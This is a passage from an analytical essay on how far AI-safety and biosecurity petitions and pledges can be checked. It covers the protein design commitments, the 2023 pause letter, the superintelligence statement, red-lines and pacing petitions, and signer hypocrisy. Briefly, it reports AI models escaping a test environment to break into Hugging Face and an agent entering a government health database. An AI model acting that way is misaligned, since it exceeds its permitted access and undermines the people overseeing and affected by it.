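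The promise not to submit covers rejected papers, which only the journal's staff and the authors know about, so comparing the signers with the journal's published authors would miss some breaches. The promise not to review is slightly easier to check here than at most journals, because Nature journals often name the referees who agree to it. A signer named this way has broken the promise, but one who reviewed anonymously would not be detected. The promise not to edit rules out almost nothing, because full-time staff run the Nature journals and few of the academics who signed would ever have had the chance to edit one.

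Signers who later published there wouldn't have satisfied the petition by paying to make their papers free to read, as authors now can. As Price noted, the petition also rejected journals that charge authors, on the grounds that fees shut out researchers with little money.

### The protein design commitments

The promises that protein designers made in March 2024 are much closer to the concerns of the AI safety letters. AI can now design new proteins, including medicines and vaccines, but it might also help someone design a toxin. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on the subject in October 2023, which led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), in which scientists "voluntarily agree" to ten commitments.

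More than 170 leaders of research teams signed the protein design pledge in 2024, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, and the total was 186 by 24 April 2025. The signatories, who include the Nobel laureates David Baker and Frances Arnold, signed as individuals. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* says a signature doesn't imply endorsement by the signer's institution, which avoids the confusion over what University College London promised when it signed the weapons pledge.

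Checking a pledge also requires care about who signed it. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools*, an announcement by a network of protein-modelling laboratories, reported 154 signers, including Yann LeCun and the former White House official Raj Panjabi. In April 2025, the statement's own page listed both men as "supporters", separately from the signatories who agreed to the commitments. Anyone relying on the announcement might have wrongly checked LeCun's record against those commitments, including the one on DNA purchases.

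The ten commitments vary a great deal in how far an outsider could check them:

| Commitment | Can an outsider check it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do research that benefits society, and refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | No | It depends on a forecast of harm, about which honest experts can disagree |
| 2. Support efforts to prepare for and respond to disease outbreaks and other emergencies | Barely | Almost any help would count, and there is no deadline |
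| 3. Obtain DNA only from providers that demonstrate standard biosecurity screening | Yes, with purchase records | Every order has a supplier and a date |
| 4. Support new ways to improve DNA screening | Barely | Papers can show that a signer helped, but nothing can show that she never will |
| 5. Continuously evaluate their own software, and seek to identify and mitigate all meaningful risks | Partly | A published evaluation shows that somebody looked, but not how hard |
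| 6. Support better methods for evaluating the software | Barely | "Support" could mean a research programme or a friendly email |
| 7. Review capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Partly | Meetings are often announced, but the signers set no interval, and a secure meeting may have no public list of attendees |
| 8. Report concerning research practices | No | Reports are usually confidential, and a failure to report leaves no trace |
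| 9. Communicate the benefits and risks of their research | Mostly | Anyone can read what signers publish with their software |
| 10. Revise the commitments as needed, and share them with new members of the field | Partly | Revisions would appear online, but conversations with students wouldn't |

The signers also agreed that "each signatory should enact these commitments in ways that are appropriate for them". Every commitment comes with suggestions for carrying it out, but none is required. The suggestions for the fifth include evaluating software before releasing it, which would be easy to check, but the commitment itself doesn't say when the evaluation must happen. A commentary on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, described the commitments as "long on general principles and relatively short on concrete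 actions", which is accurate for at least seven of the ten.

The Institute for Protein Design singles out two of the commitments as obligations on individual researchers: to report concerning practices and to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. An outsider could check the DNA purchases but not the reporting. If a signer keeps quiet after learning that a colleague wants to design a toxin, outsiders will probably never know there was anything to report.

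Buying DNA is different because a designed protein is harmless until someone makes it, which usually starts with ordering synthetic DNA from a company. Screening means that the company checks whether the order contains dangerous sequences and whether the customer is legitimate. An auditor could ask a signer's laboratory for its DNA orders since March 2024 and compare the suppliers with a list of companies that screen. Many American state universities have to release purchasing records on request, so an auditor might not need the signer's cooperation. Companies, where quite a few signers work, don't have to release theirs.

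It is difficult to list the suppliers that qualify. Five DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. By 2022 it had 23 members. New members have to show that they can screen, but *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research organisation, pointed out that the IGSC didn't retest them. Membership would therefore show that a supplier could screen orders when it joined, perhaps ten years before the laboratory ordered from it. The signers promised to use providers that "demonstrate adherence", which suggests more recent evidence.

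In June 2025, Mackelprang (2025) recommended in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* that the US government require recipients of federal grants, from 1 January 2026, to buy from providers that have passed a third-party assessment. If a public register listed those assessments, the pledge could be checked by comparing two lists. But American signers with federal grants would then have to do what they had promised anyway, so their compliance would be weaker evidence that scientists keep voluntary pledges.

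This promise may already be easy to keep. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, a petition published by a biotechnology magazine, notes that many of the largest providers screen their orders voluntarily. A laboratory that has always bought from one of them can keep the promise without changing anything. The signers at risk of breaking it are those whose laboratories were using a cheaper supplier that didn't screen, or had a good reason to start using one. A strict auditor should also ask whether a laboratory has bought a machine to make its own DNA, since it would then arguably not be buying "synthesis services" from anyone.

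An auditor might learn more from the ninth commitment. Using public material, two people could collect every protein design tool that the signers had released since 2022 and note whether each tool's paper or documentation discussed how someone might misuse it. They would need to decide beforehand whether one vague sentence about "dual use" was enough. They could then compare the tools released before March 2024 with those released afterwards, and do the same for scientists who never signed. If discussion of misuse became more common among signers but not among the others, that would be decent evidence that the commitments had changed something.

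Follow-up has mostly consisted of meetings and advice to governments. Protein designers discussed biosecurity at a roundtable in Washington in August 2024 and at a workshop in Copenhagen that November. Their views went into a comment to the US government on the safety of biological AI models (Rosetta Commons, 2025). Scientists and policymakers met again in January 2025 (Rosetta Commons, *Biodesign in Focus*, 2025). That meeting led to *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, which recommends actions on DNA screening, weighing the risks and benefits of design tools, and keeping scientists and policymakers in contact. Lynda Stuart, a former head of the Institute for Protein Design, co-chaired a study of AI and biosecurity for the US National Academies in 2025.

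Three meetings in about six months are reasonable evidence that the group was keeping its seventh commitment at that point. They don't show which of the 186 signers took part, and the meetings would have to continue to count as "regular". None of the recommended actions just described involves checking on the signers. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a check of their DNA orders, software evaluations or anything else they promised to do.

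### Refusing missile defence money

The easiest pledges to check are those where someone other than the signer keeps a record for reasons unrelated to the pledge. Elsevier's journals date their papers to help settle disputes over who discovered something first, and DNA companies send invoices to collect payment. Pledges are also easier to check when signers name the organisation they won't deal with, as they did with Elsevier and Nature Machine Intelligence, because the auditor then knows whose records to read.

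In the mid-1980s, physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell organised a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Reagan had announced the programme in 1983, and part of its budget was for university research. Several thousand academic scientists and engineers signed the pledge, including many members of the leading physics departments.

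The government records who received each research grant, when, how much and for what, and the university keeps its own accounts. Someone could in principle have checked compliance by matching the list of signers to the programme's awards to universities, much as the Leuven psychologists matched boycotters to papers. No such audit seems to have been published.

The records would have had gaps. Other military research offices handled some of the programme's grants, so an auditor would have had to trace the money to its source, which a physicist might not have known. An award might name only the professor in charge, not a colleague whose salary it paid. The signers had promised not to apply at all, but unsuccessful applications would also have been hard to find. The Elsevier audit likewise cannot detect rejected papers.

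Exposure would have been easier to establish than for most pledges, because many physicists and engineers already had military grants, and those working on lasers, sensors or computing were obvious candidates for missile defence money. An auditor could have compared signers in this group with colleagues who had similar grants but hadn't signed, and left out signers who were unlikely to be offered such money, such as theorists studying distant galaxies, however sincerely they opposed the programme.

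The missile defence pledge and the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons both concern military research, some of it secret, but the missile defence pledge would have been far easier to check. A physicist who took a grant from the missile defence programme had broken her pledge even if her research never contributed to a weapon, and an auditor could have established this without knowing what she had discovered. To show that an engineer has broken the 2018 pledge by supporting an autonomous weapon, an auditor has to find out what the weapon does, what she contributed to it and what she knew. The simpler test misses some of what the signers cared about, because a physicist could have kept her pledge while taking a grant from the Air Force for nearly the same work.

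## What record can a petition to governments or companies leave?

A petition can be scored by checking whether its addressee, usually a government or a large company, did what it asked. This is much easier than tracking individual signers as they change jobs, but the demand has to be clear enough that a refusal can be recognized. Four well-known petitions on AI differ a great deal in how clear their demands are, though none of those demands had been met by 5 December 2026.

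| Petition | Main demand | Addressee | Deadline | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | A public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, or failing that a moratorium | All AI labs, then governments | "Immediately" | Failed |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement | Governments | End of 2026 | Not met, with 26 days left |
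| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | None named | None | Not met, but cannot expire |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development | US government | None | Open, with no clear support |

### The 2023 pause letter

The pause letter contains the most specific demand of the four. Its signers asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute dates the letter 22 March 2023, so a pause that began immediately would have lasted until at least 22 September. No lab announced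 a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

The weak point in the demand was the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQ about the letter, the Future of Life Institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for power, but it didn't name a threshold. No lab announced a pause, but if every lab had announced one above a limit it chose itself, people could still have disagreed about whether the signers had got what they asked for.

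The word "public" matters here too, because an unannounced slowdown that nobody could verify would not meet the signers' request. Some labs may have trained their next models more slowly because of the letter, and at least one signer believed they had, but a private slowdown would not change the verdict.

The rest of the letter is much harder to score. The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research, but they set no dates. Governments have since done some of this. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans certain uses of AI. But the Act was already under way before anyone signed, so it is hard to count as a partial success for the letter. The institute's own answers, published nine days after the letter's date, list the Act among the initiatives it had already been supporting.

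### What the signers of the pause letter expected

In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

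Almost none of these signers had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he didn't believe any signer would expect one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

They mostly wanted attention from developers, regulators or the public. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He thought the companies had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know. Alan Winfield, who studies the ethics of robots, said a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks "even if the moratorium failed".

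They also disagreed about what should happen next. Perilli signed the request for a six-month pause but didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, a software researcher who also signed, considered the pause too little because he thought nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 at all.

This is a student paper with a small sample of people who chose to reply, so the exact mix of opinions means little. The timing is a bigger problem because nearly all the interviews took place between 20 April and 8 May, at least four weeks after the letter's date, when everyone could see that the labs hadn't paused. By then, signers could easily say they had never expected much. A question on the sign-up form, such as "How likely do you think a pause is?", would have recorded what every signer expected at the time, with almost no extra effort.

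Even so, it's hard to believe that all these people were covering up a disappointment. The letter should still be scored on the pause it demanded, even if most signers wanted attention, which it certainly got. The labs received that demand and not the signers' private hopes. With 31,810 signers, somebody's hopes will always come true, so scoring by hopes would make every large petition a success.

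### The superintelligence statement

The signers of the 2025 statement, which is one sentence long, ask for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement had more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 soon afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's highest published total is now 134,015.

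These totals don't help decide what would count as success. A treaty binding every country with a leading AI company would obviously qualify. The signers ask for "a prohibition" without saying who should impose it, so a ban in the United States alone might qualify, and on a literal reading a ban in a country as small as Luxembourg would too.

The signers don't agree on how much they are asking for. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A law that let companies build superintelligence once they had passed a strict safety test would seem to fit Russell's description. But the statement also requires scientific consensus and public buy-in, and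 a company could pass a test without either.

Failure is even harder to define. Because the petition has no deadline, it is certain to have failed only if somebody builds superintelligence without permission. People could dispute even that, because the statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release only requires it to outperform them at "most cognitive tasks". A system could meet the second standard years before the first. If the signers are right about the danger, a verdict reached after somebody has built superintelligence will be of little use.

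A scorekeeper can get around this by recording dated interim scores, for example by checking every October whether any country with a leading AI company has such a prohibition in force. In 2026, none did. The closest thing to an official American reply came at the United Nations (UN) that September, when President Donald Trump, who was calling AI "super intelligence", said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He was probably talking about AI in general, but his remark does not seem to support a prohibition.

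The condition about public buy-in also needs a number. In an American poll the institute released alongside the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which would count everybody without an opinion as an opponent. A company that wanted the prohibition lifted could instead count those people as supporters of lifting it. It would be better to fix the question and the threshold now, say 60% approval in two consecutive polls by a firm that neither side pays.

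### The red lines deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) has a deadline that is about to expire. Its signers urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI "by the end of 2026", and to make sure that the lines are operational and robustly enforced. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the petition during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 recipients of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

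A red line here means something AI must never do, or people must never do with it. The organisers give examples, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or building systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. But they don't endorse a list, and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. In theory, governments could meet the demand by agreeing on one trivial red line and enforcing it well.

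The organisers also describe what might realistically happen by the end of 2026, which is much less than the petition calls for. States could start work on a General Assembly resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries could open treaty negotiations with a joint statement by their ministers. If ministers issued such a statement on 30 December, the organisers could say that their plan was on track, but the petition would still have failed because it called for an agreement to be reached by the end of the year.

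Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the 2026 UN General Assembly debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

Very little of this talk was about agreeing on prohibitions, and the US government openly opposed any such agreement. Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. At the Security Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A group of willing countries could reach an agreement without the United States, but it wouldn't bind the country where most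 of the leading AI companies are based.

The United States and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents, which is an achievement but not an agreement on what to forbid. In 2024, before the petition existed, the two countries had also agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, which is the sort of red line the organisers want.

UN officials clearly don't think that governments have done what the signers wanted. On 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on countries to agree on international red lines and asked, "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage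 AI risks worldwide*, 2026). That year would end almost eleven months after the red lines deadline. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that the next day Guterres repeated his call to launch negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, another of the organisers' examples. He was still asking governments to start negotiations in the last week of November, so they are very unlikely to finish by 31 December. The entry should read "not fulfilled" unless something extraordinary happens in the next 26 days.

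The organisers deserve some credit for setting a date, because it lets others judge plainly whether the petition succeeded. The superintelligence statement set no date, so it can't be judged this way. By mid-2026 the organisers had also held six workshops in five countries and talked to diplomats from more than twenty. But this work doesn't show that the petition succeeded, because the petition was about what governments would do.

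### Pacing the Frontier

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this isn't guaranteed. They write that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that society may therefore need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

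Willison found that 1,324 people had signed by 2 August. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers at each company by the number of staff it had on LinkedIn. By his calculation, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the first day.

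OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that its research on self-improving AI systems pointed to the need for such tools. In their endorsements, neither company gave a date or said what the government should do first.

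Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, went through the text clause by clause. He thought it "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He objected most to the words "To realize AI's potential", which in his view treat AI as a good thing that needs only a little extra care. He also called "pace" a weasel word. He argued that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean models that break out of their test environments, while some signers were thinking of machines that replace humanity. He wanted the signers to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

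Mowshowitz endorsed the letter and agreed with much of this. He replied that the ambiguity was deliberate, and that the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. He is probably right about the signatures, but the ambiguity also makes the petition hard to score. A presidential speech, a research grant and a treaty proposal could all be called support for an international effort, and the signers don't say how much support would be enough. Soares was concerned with candour, and his wording wouldn't have fixed this problem, because "may need the option to stop" isn't a request to anybody. The petition would have been easier to score if it had included details such as a named agency, a budget and a date.

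The signers' government has so far done little of what they asked. At the UN, it argued against global governance of AI. Its deal with China on reporting AI incidents might count as a small part of an international effort, but only on a generous reading, because reporting accidents falls far short of an ability to slow AI development.

Congress has been more active. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which comes close to pacing. But none of the proposals is law, and a limit on American companies isn't the international effort the signers requested.

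The companies have meanwhile started arguing about the tools themselves. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported that they wanted to measure this by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it.

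The idea of using perplexity came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He and Kaplan both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so two of the signers are now working in public on one of the technical tools they wanted. This is progress on the problem, and it may matter more than anything the government does. But it doesn't belong in the petition's outcome record, because the petition asked for government support and the two companies can discuss perplexity without it.

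### Who gets the credit for a law?

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act next year, the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* could plausibly claim success, because the signers asked for tools to slow AI down and the government would have one within a year or so of their request.

But legislators had other reasons to act. A week before the letter, the public learned that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorneys general from 15 states demanded that evidence of the incident be preserved. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Events like these could easily lead to a law by themselves. The break-in probably also persuaded some employees to sign, so a law could follow the letter even if nobody in Congress had read it.

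Organisers also tend to ask for things that governments might do anyway. The request in *Pacing the Frontier* opens with "Building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares thought this was meant to make the companies look as if they had things under control. Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier to extend an existing policy than to invent one. If Mowshowitz is right, the wording was sensible lobbying, but it makes it harder to tell whether the petition deserves credit, since the government might have extended the policy without being asked.

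A little arithmetic shows how much depends on a number that nobody can observe. Let p be the chance of a law with the letter and q the chance without it, and assume that the letter can't make the law less likely. If the law passes, the chance that it needed the letter is:

(p − q)/p

Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 30%. If q is 25%, the probability that the letter made the difference is one in six. If q is 10%, it is two in three. The two cases differ only in the estimate of what would have happened without the letter, which the organisers and their critics will naturally disagree about.

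Officials' own words give limited evidence that a petition reached them. In September Guterres said that a growing number of the people building AI were "sounding the alarm", and that governments must not ignore concerns from "those on the frontlines". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) does not quote him naming any letter. His words sound like a reference to *Pacing the Frontier*, but he also mentioned calls for a pause, which its July signers hadn't made. He could have been thinking of several letters, or of interviews and resignations.

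An official who cites a letter may be using it to promote an older policy. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had "leveraged our letter" to urge its member states to move faster on the AI ethics principles they had adopted in 2021. UNESCO gained a new argument for an existing policy, which is a kind of influence. But showing that the letter had any effect would require checking whether the member states then moved faster, and the institute made its claim only nine days after the letter's date.

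Credit is easiest to assign when a petition addresses a small group that responds quickly. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on their own management, citing the OpenAI staff who pressed the board to bring back Altman in 2023. The board had one decision to make and reversed itself within days, so there was little time for other causes to affect the outcome. The same commenter doubted that *Pacing the Frontier* would change US policy. Credit for a treaty on AI in 2029 would be much harder to assign, because it would have years of possible causes and the organisers of at least three petitions would all claim to have started it.

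### Does a letter succeed by showing how many people agree?

Organisers reply that counting laws is the wrong way to judge a petition. The Future of Life Institute says the superintelligence statement is meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety used the same phrase about its 2023 statement on extinction.

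An opinion becomes common knowledge when everyone knows that the others share it, and knows that the others know this too. An engineer may think her company is moving too fast but say nothing, because she assumes her colleagues would find this ridiculous. If 500 of them then sign a letter, she learns that she isn't alone and that her manager has seen the same list, which makes it much easier to raise the subject in a meeting. A letter could have this effect even if every government ignored it.

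There is some evidence that this happens. Mowshowitz wrote that *Pacing the Frontier* showed stronger support than people had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the course of AI, revised his published probabilities largely because of the letter. Another reader of Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that such letters give them cover to act. But all three follow the subject closely, and may have noticed a letter that few other people did.

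A signature count can't test the claim, because it only goes up and nobody can sign against the petition. It also doesn't show clearly what share of a group agrees. A Google DeepMind employee who learned that 1.9% of her colleagues had signed *Pacing the Frontier* might conclude that nearly all of them opposed it, but many may never have seen it or may have been afraid to sign.

Signatures can also overstate agreement. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that many who signed the 2023 pause letter didn't want a six-month pause or didn't think it possible, although anyone who saw the list at the time would have supposed that thousands of experts wanted one and thought it possible. That impression was partly false, so it wasn't common knowledge even if everyone shared it.

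A survey could test the organisers' claim properly. Before launching a letter, they would put three questions to a random sample of AI researchers:

1. Do you agree with this statement?
2. What percentage of AI researchers do you think agree with it?
3. What percentage do you think other researchers would guess?

They would ask again a month after the launch. Suppose that 60% agree beforehand, but the average guess of how many agree is only 30%. If the guess then rises to 55% while agreement stays at 60%, the letter has probably done what its organisers wanted, by showing people an agreement that already existed. If the guess rises to 85% instead, the letter has misled people about their colleagues. If agreement itself rises, the letter may have persuaded some of them. The third question covers the possibility that researchers all learn what their colleagues think without realising that everyone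 else has learned it too.

News in the same month could also change the answers, as the Hugging Face break-in would have done in July 2026. To control for this, the organisers could take people who hadn't yet heard of the letter, show it to a random half of them, and compare the two halves' guesses. They should also survey legislators' staff, whom a letter is supposed to give political cover.

None of this would be expensive by the standards of these campaigns. The Future of Life Institute paid for a national poll to go with its superintelligence statement, but the results it announced cover Americans' own views, not their beliefs about what other Americans or scientists think. Struckman and Kupiec did ask signers whether they thought the signers were largely united, but only after the launch and without a comparison group. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after survey for any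 of the four petitions, and it is too late to run the first half of one. The version with two random halves would still work, at least among people who have not heard of the letters.

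## Does signing a petition commit the signer to anything?

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and compared the rapid growth he expects in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. While working for one of the leading AI companies, he said that people had to "coordinate to slow down the race" to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

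Critics call it hypocrisy to sign a warning about a danger while continuing to add to it. They argue that if the danger is as great as the signers believe, a decent person would stop, so someone who carries on either doesn't believe the warning or wants credit for it without giving anything up. A reader commenting on Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* described learning to notice when people face "zero cost for their signaling of moral principle", and signing a petition requires almost no sacrifice.

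The usual reply is that asking for a rule for everyone isn't a promise to follow it alone. A resident who petitions the council for a 20 mph limit can keep driving at the legal 30 without breaking her word. She may even think that one slow car makes the street more dangerous, because impatient drivers will overtake it, while a limit would slow everybody. *Pacing the Frontier* gave much the same reply in advance, saying that "intense competitive pressure" stops any one lab from slowing down.

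### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs must each choose between racing and holding back. The scores below are invented and stand for everything your lab's leaders care about, including safety.

| | The other lab races | The other lab holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Your lab races | 1 | 4 |
| Your lab holds back | 0 | 3 |

If the other lab races, your lab scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the other lab holds back, your lab scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better by one point either way. The other lab faces the same scores, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the same term for the labs' situation.

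Now suppose a government fines any lab that races f points. Racing is then worth 1 − f against a lab that races and 4 − f against one that holds back, while holding back is still worth 0 and 3. If the fine is above 1, holding back is the better choice in both cases. Both labs then hold back and get 3 points each instead of 1, and neither pays the fine. A lab head can therefore want the fine, sign a petition for it and race until it exists, without changing his mind.

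A lab head who signs a petition for a limit still commits himself to something. In Searle's analysis, a request expresses a want, so he ought to want the limit when it becomes achievable. If he lobbies against the bill that would create it, or looks for ways around the finished law, he can't blame competition, because the law would hold his rivals back too. Critics who suspect a signer of hypocrisy would do better to look for that kind of lobbying or evasion than at what he did before there was any law.

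### Where the reply fails

If the payoff for holding back alone were 2 instead of the zero in the table, your lab would do better to hold back even against a rival that raced, because racing would get it only 1. "We have to race because they are racing" would then be false. So the reply rests on an estimate of what a lab would lose by stopping alone, and lab heads have an obvious interest in guessing high.

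Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. This suggests that "no lab can stop alone" is too strong, but it doesn't refute the signers, because a pause after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended slowdown.

The reply is also weaker for an engineer than for a lab. If one engineer among thousands quits, her employer hardly slows down and its rivals gain almost nothing, so she can't argue that refusing would put those rivals ahead. She can say that quitting wouldn't help anyone, which is probably true, but that's a different excuse and would apply to work on nearly anything.

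Some employees have a better argument for staying. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Gao's job is to keep increasingly powerful models in line with human values and what users intend. If his leaving would make OpenAI's models less safe, his own warning gives him a reason to stay. A colleague whose job is to make training runs faster can't make this argument.

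Sometimes a signer could already do what the petition asks for. For example, a chief executive might sign a call for a law requiring labs to publish their safety tests, but not publish his own lab's tests. If he published them, a rival might learn a little, but outsiders could check his models even if no other lab published, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the law.

### Cohen's question to rich egalitarians

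Political philosophers have argued about this problem in relation to money. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), G. A. Cohen asked how people who believe in economic equality, including himself, can keep incomes far above the average.

Cohen's main opponent was John Rawls, who held that the primary subject of social justice is "the basic structure of society", meaning the way major institutions distribute rights, duties and advantages (quoted in Rondel, *G.A. Cohen and the Logic of Egalitarian Congruence*). On this view, a surgeon can vote for high taxes, pay them in full and still bargain for the best salary she can get. Cohen thought voting and paying taxes were not enough. He held that equality is "a moral as well as a political responsibility", as Pleasants (2023) puts it in *If You’re an Egalitarian … So What?*.

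Rawls allowed unequal pay if it made the worst-off better off, for instance by getting talented people to work harder. Cohen answered that the high pay is often necessary only because talented people won't work as hard for less. A talented surgeon can't treat that unwillingness as a fact outside her control, since she is one of the people making it true.

A lab head who says that nobody can stop the race is in a similar position, since his rivals race partly because he does. In the two-lab game, both heads can give this excuse, and each will be right about the other. But neither can honestly talk about the race as though he had no part in it. A lab head who means what he signed should at least announce that he would stop if the others verifiably did. He would lose nothing if they turned the offer down, and if they accepted he would get 3 instead of 1.

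The comparison with money also helps the labs in one respect. A rich egalitarian's gift of a thousand pounds helps whoever receives it, whatever other rich people do. But if one lab declines to train a dangerous model and a rival trains the same thing a month later, the first lab may have helped nobody. The egalitarian can object that one gift hardly changes the distribution of wealth, or that giving alone would set her children back against their friends, which a tax on everyone wouldn't do. Cohen's question is still harder for her than for the lab head, at least while the zero in the table is about right. It seems about as hard for an engineer whose departure wouldn't help rivals or harm safety as it is for the egalitarian.

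Proving that a signer is a hypocrite wouldn't refute the petition. A heavy smoker can be right that the government should tax tobacco. But hypocrites may lose the standing to blame other people. Cohen argued in a later essay, *Casting the First Stone* (2006), that someone who has done the same thing may be in no position to condemn it, even if the condemnation is true. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace attributes this loss of standing to unfairness, because hypocrites protect themselves from the blame they direct at their equals. The philosopher Macalaster Bell rejects the idea that hypocrites lose standing and thinks their blame can be apt.

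This dispute matters less for petitions because asking for a law doesn't involve blaming anybody. A lab head can ask the US government for tools to slow AI development while his own lab races. But if he condemns a competitor for racing, the competitor can fairly point out that he is racing too.

### A test for an implied commitment

A petition contains no promise, but it can carry an implied commitment for a particular signer if three conditions hold:

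1. The signer is among the addressees.
2. The signer can perform the act alone.
3. The demand does not depend on others acting.

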